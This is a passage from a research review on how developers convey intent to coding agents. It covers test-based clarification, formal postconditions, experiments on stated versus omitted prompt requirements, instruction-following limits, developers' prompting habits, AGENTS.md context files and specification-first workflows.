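That second condition often fails in practice. Chan and Cotterell tried the method on six small models, using the functions from CodeARC. Starting from ten examples, it raised the accuracy of five of them, by up to 22 percentage points, but the best still reached only 41.5%. The program to which the models gave the highest probability was right much less often than that probability implied. The method often settled on a wrong program after too few questions.

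TiCoder has a similar weakness, because it can find a useful test only if the candidate programs differ. Richter and Papadakis observed that a model may settle on a single reading of a request. If every candidate keeps one copy of each duplicate, no test will distinguish them, and TiCoder will not ask whether the user wanted to drop both copies. An agent could ask the user an open question instead, but it would first have to recognise that the request is ambiguous. *CONTRA* (2026) also runs alternative programs to find the choices that affect the result, and brings this kind of question to current coding agents, including Claude Code.

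Even when a test doesn't rule anything out, it can help people say what they mean. One task in the TiCoder study involved an "increasing contiguous subsequence", a run of neighbouring numbers in which each is larger than the last. Participants without tests had trouble asking the researchers about it. One had to invent an example, asking whether the list 1, 2, 4, 1 meant multiplying 1 by 2 by 4.

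### Conditions that cover every input

Lahiri, who also worked on TiCoder, calls his proposal for machine-checkable conditions *intent formalization* and regards tests as its simplest form. A test covers one input, while a postcondition states what must be true of the result for every input. A program can check a postcondition each time it runs, and for some languages a verifier can prove that the code will always satisfy it. In the most ambitious version, the specification is complete enough for software to generate correct code from it automatically.

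Models can already write useful postconditions. Lahiri reports that these postconditions caught about one in eight of the bugs in a collection from large, real Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed.

The main difficulty is confirming that the conditions match what the user meant. A program can be tested against a specification, but only the user can say whether the specification is right. Lahiri suggests judging a specification by whether it is sound, meaning it accepts every correct result, and complete, meaning it rejects every incorrect one.

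Completeness is especially hard to judge by reading. Lahiri gives a postcondition for a user who wants to drop every number that repeats: the result must contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input, and no others. For the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, it accepts the intended result 1, 3, 4 and rejects 1, 2, 3, 4. But it also accepts 4, 3, 1 and 1, 1, 3, 4, because it doesn't restrict the order of the numbers or how often each may appear in the result.

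*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) describes the same problem in terms of sets. U is the set of programs the user would accept, and S is the set that satisfies the specification. If the specification reflects a good description of the task, S should contain all of U, but it will usually contain other programs too. For example, a request to create a file at a certain location may leave out who should own the file and what it should contain.

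Astrogator, a system by Councilman and colleagues, makes the specification easier to confirm by writing it in a formal language that resembles English. The user checks this version of the request, and Astrogator checks the generated code against it. In a test on 21 tasks in Ansible, a language for setting up and managing servers, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. These figures measure how well it compares code with a specification, not how often a user would notice that the specification left something out.

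Even experts can miss such omissions. In one case Lahiri describes, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an automated check showed that an empty result would always satisfy it. A concrete example might have helped the reviewers, since it is easy to see that the result for 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 should not be empty.

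## An experiment on omitting requirements and on stating them all

Developers who keep running into missing requirements may decide to write down everything they can think of. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested both prompts that omit requirements and prompts that state nearly all of them. Models met a requirement less often when the prompt left it out, but they also met a stated requirement less often when the prompt contained many others.

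The experiment is about prompts that a developer writes once and builds into an application, such as the standing instructions for a travel chatbot. Such a prompt has to work for many requests that the developer never sees, whereas someone who asks a coding agent for a single change can read the result and reply. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent to a built-in prompt is a context file.

Some findings should carry over to single requests, especially those about which requirements models meet by default and how easily the defaults change. The exact percentages probably won't, because an agent can look things up in the project and correct its work over many steps.

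### Twenty requirements per task

Yang and colleagues drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code to a learner, giving travel advice, and writing product descriptions for an online shop. About 35% of the requirements came from prompts that developers had published. GPT-4o proposed the rest, either by brainstorming likely failures (23%) or by analysing the mistakes of smaller models (42%). The researchers kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators considered it important. The requirements for explaining code include opening with a summary, explaining any jargon, describing any error handling, and staying within 500 words.

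Each prompt consisted of a one-line description of the task and ten of the task's 20 requirements. The researchers put the requirements in a random circular order and took ten in a row from each starting point, which produced 20 prompts per task. Every requirement appeared in ten of them and was missing from the other ten, so the researchers could compare how often models met it in each case.

A Python script or a language model then checked the outputs against all 20 requirements, including those omitted from the prompt. A person reviewed 1,095 verdicts and agreed with about 96% of them. The main comparison used Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

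### What models do without being told

On average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt omitted it. The largest drop was 93.1 points. But in 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which Yang and colleagues call guessing the requirement. Stating the requirement could hardly have helped in those cases.

| Requirements | Guessed |
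|---|---|
| **By subject** | |
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| **By when they apply** | |
| Always | 53.2% |
| Only under some condition | 22.9% |
| **By where the researchers found them** | |
| Developers' published prompts | 65.2% |
| Brainstorming | 40.0% |
| Analysis of models' mistakes | 21.5% |

Format rules are easy for a model to guess because many of them suit almost everyone. Most readers like a summary at the start, for example, and Yang and colleagues suggest that models have already learned in training to put one there. The same habit then works for every input.

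A conditional requirement is harder because the model has to notice that the condition applies and then think of the right response. A travel adviser should warn about the weather only if it could disrupt the planned activities, and nothing in a request for a seven-day itinerary points to the weather. The scoring makes models look better at this than they are, because an output passes automatically when the condition doesn't apply. If bad weather is relevant to a fifth of the trips and the model never mentions it, the model still scores 80%.

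The breakdown is less reliable than the overall result. Only five of the 60 requirements concern format. Of the 24 conditional ones, 21 came from brainstorming or from models' mistakes, and those based on mistakes are bound to be ones that models tend to miss. Some of the gap between conditional and unconditional requirements may therefore reflect how the researchers found the requirements.

The 41.1% figure also depends on the task. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with health advice and lesson plans, models guessed only 25.1% of unstated requirements.

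Developers don't seem to be good at predicting what a model will miss. Models would have met about two-thirds of the requirements in the published prompts without being told. Only 14.3% of those requirements were conditional, so the prompts mostly left out the special cases where models needed help.

### Why a correct guess may not last

A model may meet an unstated requirement with one prompt and miss it with another. For 65% of requirements, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a correct guess, compared with an average rate of 41.1%. Across prompts, the scores for an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice that of a stated one. The prompts differed only in which other requirements they contained, so editing one line can change behaviour that the line doesn't cover.

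Conflicts between requirements don't explain why results vary more when requirements are unstated. When the researchers excluded requirements that interfered with each other, the variation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but remained between 7 and 8 points for unstated ones. One requirement, to include safety advice for people travelling alone, conflicted with nothing else on the list, but when it was unstated, how often models met it still varied widely from prompt to prompt.

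A new version of the model can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues compared three releases of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Most scores stayed about the same or improved after an update, but 22.9% got worse. Scores fell by more than 20 points for about 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for output that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version.

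This probably happens because model developers train each version to follow instructions better, which helps it meet stated requirements. They have no similar reason to preserve a default that one application relies on.

A 5.9% chance of a serious fall is small for a single requirement. But if an application depends on ten unstated requirements, each with that chance independently of the others, the chance that at least one falls seriously is about 46% (1 − 0.941¹⁰).

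The developer may also take a long time to notice. Let *p* be the chance that one output reveals the problem. This is the chance that the requirement is relevant, times the chance that the model then violates it, times the chance that the developer spots the violation. To have a 95% chance of finding the problem, the developer must read this many outputs:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If a requirement matters for a fifth of inputs, the model violates it on half of those inputs, and the developer spots every violation, then *p* is 0.1 and the developer has to read 29 outputs. A developer who spots only half of the violations has to read 59. Developers have to repeat this after every update, and few will do it by hand.

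### The cost of stating everything

To measure the effect of longer prompts, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on prompts with 1, 5, 10 or 19 requirements. When a prompt stated just one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

Compliance fell much more for some requirements than for others. GPT-4o became 81.3 percentage points less likely to use analogies and examples when explaining code, and Llama 3.3 became 63.9 points less likely to say whether transport was seasonal or subject to availability. Compliance fell by more than five points for over a third of all requirements.

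Part of the problem was that requirements interfered with each other. In 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered the score for the other by more than five points. For instance, asking for descriptions of error handling made the explanation less accessible to beginners. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) likewise found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that tension between instructions is an important reason why performance falls as the number of instructions grows.

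Yang and colleagues attribute the losses without an obvious conflict to the models' limited ability to follow instructions. That is plausible, but checking requirements in pairs can miss a conflict that involves many of them at once. For example, an explanation of code can easily include an analogy and stay within 500 words. If it must also cover the execution order, dependencies, side effects, edge cases and possible applications, doing both is much harder, and a human writer might drop the analogy too.

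Despite the penalty, it still helps to state requirements that the model would otherwise miss. In the tests on health advice and lesson plans, models met stated requirements 78.5% of the time even when a prompt contained 19 of them, compared with 59.5% for unstated requirements. The two averages may cover different sets of models, but the gap is large. The best requirements to remove are those the model would meet anyway, because stating them adds nothing and can make the model miss others.

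### Choosing what to state

Yang and colleagues built a tool that searches for the requirements worth stating. Each requirement can be either stated or left out, so 19 requirements give more than 500,000 combinations, and the tool tries only nine of them. It scores each combination by how well the outputs meet all the requirements, stated or not, and uses the scores so far to choose the next one.

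They also tested a tool that rewrites the whole prompt, guided by the same checks. It tended to put the requirements in a more logical order and merge related ones, and sometimes dropped a few. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 and the prompt length in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Prompt | Explaining code | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 requirements | 75.4% (342 tokens) | 80.3% (299) | 83.5% (303) |
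| Selected requirements | 77.3% (187) | 81.0% (170) | 92.2% (147) |
| Rewritten prompt | 84.2% (337) | 81.1% (281) | 91.3% (220) |

The paper reports an average gain of 4.8% across the two tools, with 3.8 points from selecting requirements and 5.8 from rewriting. Yang and colleagues report that selection also shortened the prompts by 43%, though the token counts in the table imply slightly more. Selection removed 77% of the format requirements, compared with 53% of requirements overall, which fits the finding that models usually get format right without being told.

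Most of the gain from selection came from the product description task. The gain on the other two tasks was less than two points, though it is still useful to match the full prompt's score with a prompt little more than half as long.

The success of rewriting shows that presentation can matter even when the facts are mostly the same. Lucchetti and colleagues found little benefit from standard terminology, but they studied descriptions of single small functions. Order and grouping can matter more when there are 19 requirements.

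The detailed checks may mainly make the search faster. An ordinary prompt optimiser, guided only by a general score for each output, did worse than the tool that used the checks when both could try the same number of prompts. When the researchers gave it the same dollar budget for the code-explanation task, it came within 0.2 points of that tool but took 2.8 times as long.

Yang and colleagues also tried their tools on a coding agent. They took a prompt from a Cursor editor users' forum, with 25 rules for building websites, and ran the agent with Qwen3-30B, a small model. The original prompt scored 44.1%. Selection raised this to 47.4% and cut the prompt from 431 tokens to 121. Rewriting reached 53.5% with 654 tokens, and OpenAI's general-purpose prompt optimiser reached 50.4% with 1,158. The two longest prompts scored highest, so the gains didn't come from brevity alone. However, the experiment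 tested only one prompt and one model.

### Long prompts in 2026

Newer models' performance drops less on long prompts, and the improvement has been greatest for simple instructions. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the 500. The performance of GPT-4o, which Yang and colleagues also used, declined early as the number of required words increased.

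Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). The new models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of 5,000, but DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of 2,000. Including a word is an unusually easy instruction, though, because the word can go almost anywhere and rarely conflicts with the others.

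*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested requirements more like those in Yang's experiment. Models wrote documents from an outline in which individual sections had their own requirements, including what to discuss. When the maximum for short documents was raised from four requirements per section to eight, GPT-5.5's score fell only from 0.97 to 0.93, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano's fell from 0.71 to 0.47. Claude Fable 5's score fell from 0.92 to 0.81, so even strong models can still do worse with more requirements.

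Scores were lower when every requirement applied to the whole document, as in Yang's experiment. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 on these tasks, which had at most ten requirements. But adding requirements didn't change its score, and GPT-5 nano did equally well. The software that generated the tasks didn't check whether requirements contradicted each other, which may explain part of the result.

If a model can follow 20 ordinary requirements nearly as well as one, developers gain less by removing those it would meet by default. Keeping them in the prompt also offers some protection when an update changes the defaults. Choosing which requirements to include still makes sense for small models and when requirements conflict.

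A high average success rate across requirements can be misleading when a task needs all of them met at once. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, such as words to include or avoid and an exact number of paragraphs. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 5 followed all of them. The last column gives the success rate per rule that would produce this result if every rule were equally hard and failures were independent.

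| Rules | All rules followed | Implied success per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | – |

A fall of three points per rule is enough to turn a prompt that nearly always works into one that usually fails.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) found that failures are nearly independent. She used harder constraints, such as never using a particular letter or making each sentence longer than the last. Once there were seven constraints, GPT-5.5 met all of them less than half the time, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. Asking the model to plan first didn't help. Few software projects have constraints like these, so the limits are probably too low for ordinary requirements.

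Some coding rules are also harder to follow than others. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 almost always respected a limit on line length when it was the only style rule. With five other rules, Gemini did so only 20% of the time and Claude only 2%. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) tests newer models as coding agents over several rounds of requests. The models follow isolated rules about file locations or text encoding almost perfectly, but do much worse on rules that require continuous planning and coordination across the project. Working in Claude Code, GLM-5.2 satisfied 80.4% of individual constraints but scored only 12.7% on the benchmark's stricter measure.

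## How developers decide how much to explain

Developers have to decide what to mention in a prompt without knowing what the agent would do if they left it out. They leave out requirements that the agent can't guess and spell out others that it would have met anyway, often in the same prompt.

### Speakers who thought they were clear

People tend to overestimate how well they have made themselves understood. The psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly measured this in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002). In each of 40 pairs, a speaker read 16 ambiguous sentences aloud to a listener, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun". The speaker tried to convey one meaning, for example that the man had the gun, and the listener had to work out which meaning was intended. After each sentence, the speaker turned around to avoid seeing the listener's face and judged whether the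 listener had understood.

Speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but listeners understood only 61% of the sentences, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper. Keysar and Henly also played recordings to 37 people who knew the intended meanings and who estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, which is slightly too low. Knowing the intended meaning therefore doesn't fully explain why speakers overestimated their success. Keysar attributes the overestimate to the act of speaking, which takes effort and makes speakers very aware of every pause and stress they use to make their meaning clear.

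Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, adds that the speakers knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous. When listeners misunderstood, speakers thought they had understood 46% of the time. The opposite mistake, doubting a listener who had understood, happened only 12% of the time. (Both news reports describe the 46% as the share of apparent successes that were really failures, but that doesn't fit the other figures. The reading given here does: 0.88 × 61% + 0.46 × 39% ≈ 72%.)

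Listeners were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so asking them whether they had understood would not have helped much. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* describes a later experiment with Chinese speakers in which listeners chose the right meaning 44% of the time but thought they had done so 85% of the time. The speakers guessed that listeners had chosen correctly 70% of the time.

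The illusion may also affect professionals at work. Researchers at the University of Chicago cite a study of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not recognise the point the departing intern considered most important, yet the interns rated the handovers as high quality.

Developers may have the same illusion about coding agents, but this is an inference. They can reread their prompts, which may help. But the speakers in Keysar and Henly's study knew their sentences were ambiguous, and developers usually have no such warning.

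### Requirements that never reached the prompt

In *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation*, Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2025) observed people leaving requirements out altogether, which the experiments with ambiguous sentences don't explain. Eight graduate students and eight professional developers used GitHub Copilot or GPT-Engineer to create or edit small codebases. Each participant did three tasks while thinking aloud, which produced 48 prompts.

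| What the prompt included | Prompts (of 48) |
|---|---|
| What the program should do | 47 |
| A description of the problem | 27 |
| The layout of the screen | 23 |
| How the user moves through the program | 23 |
| Constraints | 15 |
| How to write the code | 11 |
| How to handle errors | 9 |
| Examples that could serve as tests | 3 |

In 20 of the 48 tasks, the prompt lacked at least one requirement that the participant had said aloud before writing it. Thirteen of the 16 participants did this at least once. They clearly knew these requirements, since they had said them only a minute or two earlier. Eibl and colleagues suggest that writing a prompt takes so much mental effort that developers leave out some of what they intend. Some participants may also have left a point out on purpose because they expected the tool to handle it, and the counts don't show which omissions were deliberate.

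Participants often noticed an omission only when they saw the result. One realised they should have asked for a program that kept checking for input. Three were unsure what the tools could do or how specific a prompt needed to be.

Participants weren't noticeably happier with the code when they gave more detail. Highly detailed prompts had almost no correlation with satisfaction (0.09), and prompts with instructions on how to write the code had a negative correlation (−0.37). These correlations are small, and the tools were weak. GPT-Engineer ran on GPT-3.5, and the average rating was 2.8 out of 5. Participants may also have given more guidance on the harder tasks.

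### How experienced developers write prompts

Experienced developers seem to prefer explaining too much to explaining too little. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers at work and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years of professional experience. Twelve of those observed and 43 of those surveyed said prompts need clear context and explicit instructions. One respondent described supplying file names, variables and error messages to keep the agent's changes small and specific. Another treated the agent as "a smart kid that knows nothing about you and the outside world".

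The longest prompt or plan from each observed developer ranged from 43 to 917 words, with a median of 189. One developer wanted users to be able to score annotations from 1 to 4. In the prompt, the developer described the key presses, where the score should appear and when to save it, then listed three steps and named the files and functions involved. At the end, the developer told the agent to do only the first step.

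Survey respondents often blamed vagueness when an agent did badly. Twenty-eight said that agents were suitable for following well-defined plans, and two disagreed. Seven said that agents were unsuitable for vague or open-ended tasks, and none said they were suitable. But Huang and colleagues recorded what developers believed and did. They didn't compare detailed prompts with shorter ones for the same task, which matters because a task that a developer can describe precisely is probably also easier.

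In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) compared ten experienced developers' prompts with their results by giving them all the same tasks. The developers used GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to add a tournament-creation feature to an unfamiliar golf application of about 67,000 lines. A document described the required behaviour, and 136 automated tests checked it. Qiao and colleagues grouped the developers by how many tests their code passed and how well they could explain their work afterwards.

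Four developers scored high on both measures, passing 104.5 tests on average. They mostly described how the interface should behave and were the most likely of any group to say what would count as finished. Another four scored low on both, passing 43.5 tests on average. They more often specified implementation details, such as data values and rules, or referred to specific code.

This doesn't show that implementation detail causes failure. The groups differ in tests passed partly because the researchers used that score to form them. Developers may also start dictating the code because their agent is failing, in which case the failure causes the detail. One of the remaining two developers described interface behaviour in over half of their prompts, a larger share than in the successful group, and passed only 31 tests.

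The difference is still plausible, because a developer new to a codebase knows what the screen should do but may be wrong about how the code should do it. A mistaken instruction about the code makes the result worse if the agent follows it.

### Why developers explain too much

Yang and colleagues found that models met 65.2% of the requirements from developers' published prompts without being told to. Much of the text in those prompts was therefore unnecessary, at least for the models they tested. Developers may include it for several reasons.

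Developers can't see what the agent already knows. Participants in the study by Eibl and colleagues reported this, and the 65.2% is what one would expect if developers have to guess, but it doesn't prove that they are guessing. A developer may know that a model usually gives a summary first and still ask for one, in case the next version doesn't. Some requirements may also have been written for an older model that needed them.

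Developers may blame a failure on missing detail when it has another cause. When Eibl's participants got poor code from a prompt they considered vague, they tended not to blame the tool. One said the result made sense "due to lack of specificity that I provided". Many of the students studied by Nguyen and colleagues also added detail after a failure. But Tang and colleagues found that agents often failed to follow instructions that were already clear, and adding detail doesn't address the cause of those failures. Google's developers, by contrast, often responded to a failure by sending exactly the same prompt again.

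Published advice is a weaker explanation for how much detail developers give. Google's developers kept their prompts very short despite advice to add detail. Some advice also favours brevity. For example, Anthropic encourages developers to leave the details to Claude, and *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) quotes a recommendation to keep CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines. The paper adds that no controlled comparison has tested this kind of guidance. One developer whom Huang and colleagues observed described prompting as "trial and error". It is not known whether reading advice makes people write longer prompts.

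Writing an extra sentence also takes much less time than a wrong build wastes. Suppose a sentence takes 20 seconds to write, and a wrong build wastes 20 minutes. The sentence is worth writing if it reduces the chance of a wrong build by more than 1.7 percentage points (20 ÷ 1,200). A developer who isn't sure whether the agent needs a sentence should therefore usually include it.

This fits the difference between Google's short prompts, which produced an edit in under a second, and the much longer prompts Huang and colleagues saw. But agents also get larger tasks, which need more explanation anyway, and no experiment has varied the consequences of failure to see whether prompts get longer. The calculation also leaves out a drawback developers don't see, which is that models may follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt contains many.

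Not knowing which requirements an agent would miss can lead a developer to explain too little or too much. General rules probably come to mind more easily than the special cases where agents need help, which would explain why adding more text often fails to supply the missing information. This is an inference from several studies, none of which followed the same developers through both mistakes.

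### Explanations that apply to every session

Developers can avoid repeating themselves by putting their explanations in a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub in October 2026 and found such files in 26.3% of them. Among the 89 most popular projects, the share was 59.6%. The median project had 818 words of instructions, and a tenth had more than 3,000.

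In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 2,303 context files from 1,925 projects. They read 332 of the files and recorded which topics each one covered.

| Topic | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, such as code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process | 65.1% |
| Building and running the program | 63.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
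| Performance | 14.5% |
| User interface | 8.7% |

The common topics include many things an agent could learn by reading the project, such as how to run the tests. But it can't learn from the code how fast a page must load or which data must never leave the company. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers provide few safeguards for security and performance. That may be right, but a missing topic doesn't always mean that a requirement was left out, because some projects need nothing beyond what a competent agent would do by default.

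Context files also tend to grow. In a sample of 100 later changes to them, 66 added instructions, 32 revised existing ones and only 19 deleted any. The median gap between changes was about a day and a half, longer than one would expect if developers added rules mainly to fix prompts that had just failed. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues think developers add instructions as new needs come up in the project.

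Zarzycki used language models to classify the statements in the files and found that 74.0% of instructions came without a reason. A reason could help an agent recognise an exception. For example, an agent told only to avoid a certain library has no basis for deciding whether the ban also covers test code. However, the count doesn't show whether reasons help in practice.

### Do context files help?

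Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether agents complete more tasks with a context file than without one. They collected 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files, and took another 300 from projects without them in SWE-bench, a standard benchmark of real software problems. Four agents attempted each task without a context file and with a model-generated one. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own files. Automatic tests checked the code.

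The table shows their results alongside those of two other controlled studies.

| Study | Context file | Tasks | Effect on success | Effect on cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Written by developers | 138 | +2.4%, not significant | Cost up by as much as 19% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Generated by a model | 138 | −2%, not significant | Cost up 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Generated by a model | 300 | −0.5%, not significant | Cost up 20% |
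| Khatri | Written by developers | 17 | None measurable | Little or none overall |
| Lulla and colleagues | Written by developers | 124 | Not measured | Median time down 29%, output down 17% |

The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, but neither kind clearly beat having no file. The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for some of the extra cost. Overviews of the codebase, which vendors recommend, didn't help agents reach the relevant files any sooner.

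These results are weaker evidence about the intent gap than they seem. A model that had seen the finished solution wrote the description of each new task and was instructed to be precise, so the context file had little to add. The tests also checked whether the code worked, and would usually pass code that ignored the project's naming conventions or used the wrong tool. A context file can therefore bring the code closer to what developers want without raising the success rate. Gloaguen and colleagues consider the files useful for unusual coding practices, and advise developers to include only instructions that the project's README doesn't already contain.

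In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) also found no benefit for correctness when testing Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. Khatri examined failures that came close to passing and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. In one, the agent wrote the right optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, the task required renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent renewed it only after a request had failed. If the task description didn't mention the timing, the second failure could equally count as a missing requirement.

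The study is too small to rule out a useful effect. With 17 tasks, it had a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement, and Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take 120 to 200 tasks.

One project in the study shows what a good instruction might look like. Its context file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt, compared with 3.7 without it, and finished about 23% sooner. Only five tasks came from this project, so the difference could be chance, but it is plausible that the warning helped, because an agent can't tell how slow the tests are until it has run them.

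Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found larger savings with Codex, whose median time on 124 small changes from ten projects fell from 99 to 70 seconds. This appears to contradict Gloaguen and colleagues, who found higher costs and also tested Codex with a version of GPT-5.2. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. In Lulla's experiment the agent wrote less, but the median total of text read and written rose by about 1%, so shorter runs were not necessarily cheaper. Lulla and colleagues also limited their experiment to files that covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose, and to changes of at most 100 lines.

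Even when rules help, the information in them may not be the reason. Zarzycki mentions a study in which random rules improved agents' results as much as carefully chosen ones. A permanent explanation can also become wrong, and agents may follow an outdated file over the code, as the title of *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) indicates. A mistake in a context file affects every session until somebody notices it, rather than just the one task that a mistake in a prompt would affect.

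### Writing the specification first

Some teams go further and write a full specification before the agent writes any code. In *specification-first* (or spec-driven) development, people describe the intended change in a structured document, review it and settle open questions. The agent then builds from the document, and the team checks the result against it. GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro are tools for this.

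Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi (2026) argue in *Mind the Intent Gap* that teams should work out together what to tell an agent. A developer given a sparse task description used to know the system, remember earlier discussions and be able to ask a colleague. An agent can ask only the person prompting it, who may not know the answer if it has to come from a designer or tester. On this view, one developer can't close the gap by writing better prompts, because no single developer knows all the requirements.

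In their method, one person describes the change and specialists analyse it from their own fields. Other specialists review the analyses and write down a verdict before the group meets, so they don't influence each other. Once the group agrees, nobody may alter the document while the agent is building. If the document leaves a decision open, the agent has to ask. The team then compares the product with the document and can send the change back for small corrections or to rethink the intent.

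There is little direct evidence that this works. About ten employees at Ni2, the company where the method originated, have used it for 19 changes, some of them unfinished. Most describe it positively. Tacheny and colleagues plan a controlled experiment with students but have no results yet.

The best evidence for it is indirect. In a randomised experiment by Ma and colleagues, practice in stating requirements led to better programs. The developers Huang and colleagues surveyed also overwhelmingly considered agents good at following well-defined plans. However, Ma's participants were describing programs that already existed, whereas a team specifying something new has no existing program to describe.

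A complete document may also not be worth the effort. Even experts can overlook a gap in a specification, as in the case Lahiri describes. Language models make it easy to produce pages that nobody reads. Tacheny and colleagues describe someone turning a three-line need into a forty-page document, which the next person asks an agent to reduce to five bullet points.

A specification also takes much more time than an extra sentence. If it takes two hours to write and review, and reduces the chance of a wrong build from 40% to 20%, it saves time only when a wrong build wastes more than ten hours (2 ÷ 0.2). A wrong build might waste that much time on a change to a payment system, but not on a new button that an agent can redo in minutes.

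Many developers choose something in between. Two of the developers Huang and colleagues observed worked with their agents on plans of more than 70 steps, but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. They still had to think through the whole change in advance, but they could check the result every few steps and correct the plan before the agent built further on a mistake.

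## Requirements that appear after the agent has started work

Many developers tell the agent part of what they want, look at the result and then say what should be different, rather than planning the whole change in advance. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "progressive specification". It analysed 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent in 11,579 editor sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot. It classified every message, whereas the study of 20,574 sessions, which several of the same researchers carried out later, counted only the cases where a developer objected.

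### What developers' messages do

Three researchers developed the categories over four rounds, and GPT-5 mini then labelled the messages. Its input for each label included the message itself, the developer's previous message and the assistant's last reply. About 30% of messages received more than one label, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| What the message does | Example | Share of messages |
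|---|---|---|
| Asks for new or changed code | "set up the database connection" | 34.5% |
| Reports a failure | "table doesn't update until I refresh" | 24.0% |
| Asks a question | How the program works out an icon's position | 19.2% |
| Hands over other work | Starting a server or writing documentation | 16.5% |
| Supplies facts or rules | "only analyze; do not modify the code" | 14.1% |
| Steers the session | "continue" | 11.5% |
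| Asks for a check | Whether the current code is correct | 4.0% |

Two researchers labelled 400 of the messages themselves. Measured against their labels, the model's average F1 score, which reflects both missed and wrong labels, was 0.80 out of 1.

Only 5.9% of messages asked for something new, while 24.8% asked for adjustments to existing or unfinished code. Another 7.2% corrected code that ran but wasn't what the developer meant. These messages could be as short as "Nope, still gray" because the earlier conversation provided the context.

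Opening messages were about twice as long as later ones (1,003 characters versus 499) and four times as likely to ask for something new. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers mostly refine partly finished results instead of describing the complete task at the start.

The figures support a weaker version of that claim. A request to adjust existing code can fully describe a small change to a program written last year, and most programming is work on existing code. 58% of the sessions had three messages or fewer, which leaves little room for gradual refinement. The other 42% supplied at least 73% of the messages, so the percentages mainly describe the longer sessions.

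Most of the projects were small and new. A single contributor worked on 67.3% of the repositories, and the median project had 15 saved changes over four days of activity. Someone building a personal project is often both the customer and the programmer, and can change the requirements without consulting anybody. A team that has promised a feature to a client has less freedom to change them.

### Missed intent and changed intent

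Tang and colleagues identify two reasons for the gradual pattern. One is that the assistant's output sometimes didn't match what the developer had wanted all along. For example, one developer asked why the assistant wasn't following an existing file of preferences.

In other cases, what the developer wanted had changed. One developer asked, "Can we convert back to cmdliner?", referring to a software library the project had used before. The assistant may have done exactly what the developer asked the first time. Changes elsewhere in a program can also create a requirement. For example, a developer added a field to the code that stores data and then needed the screens to show it.

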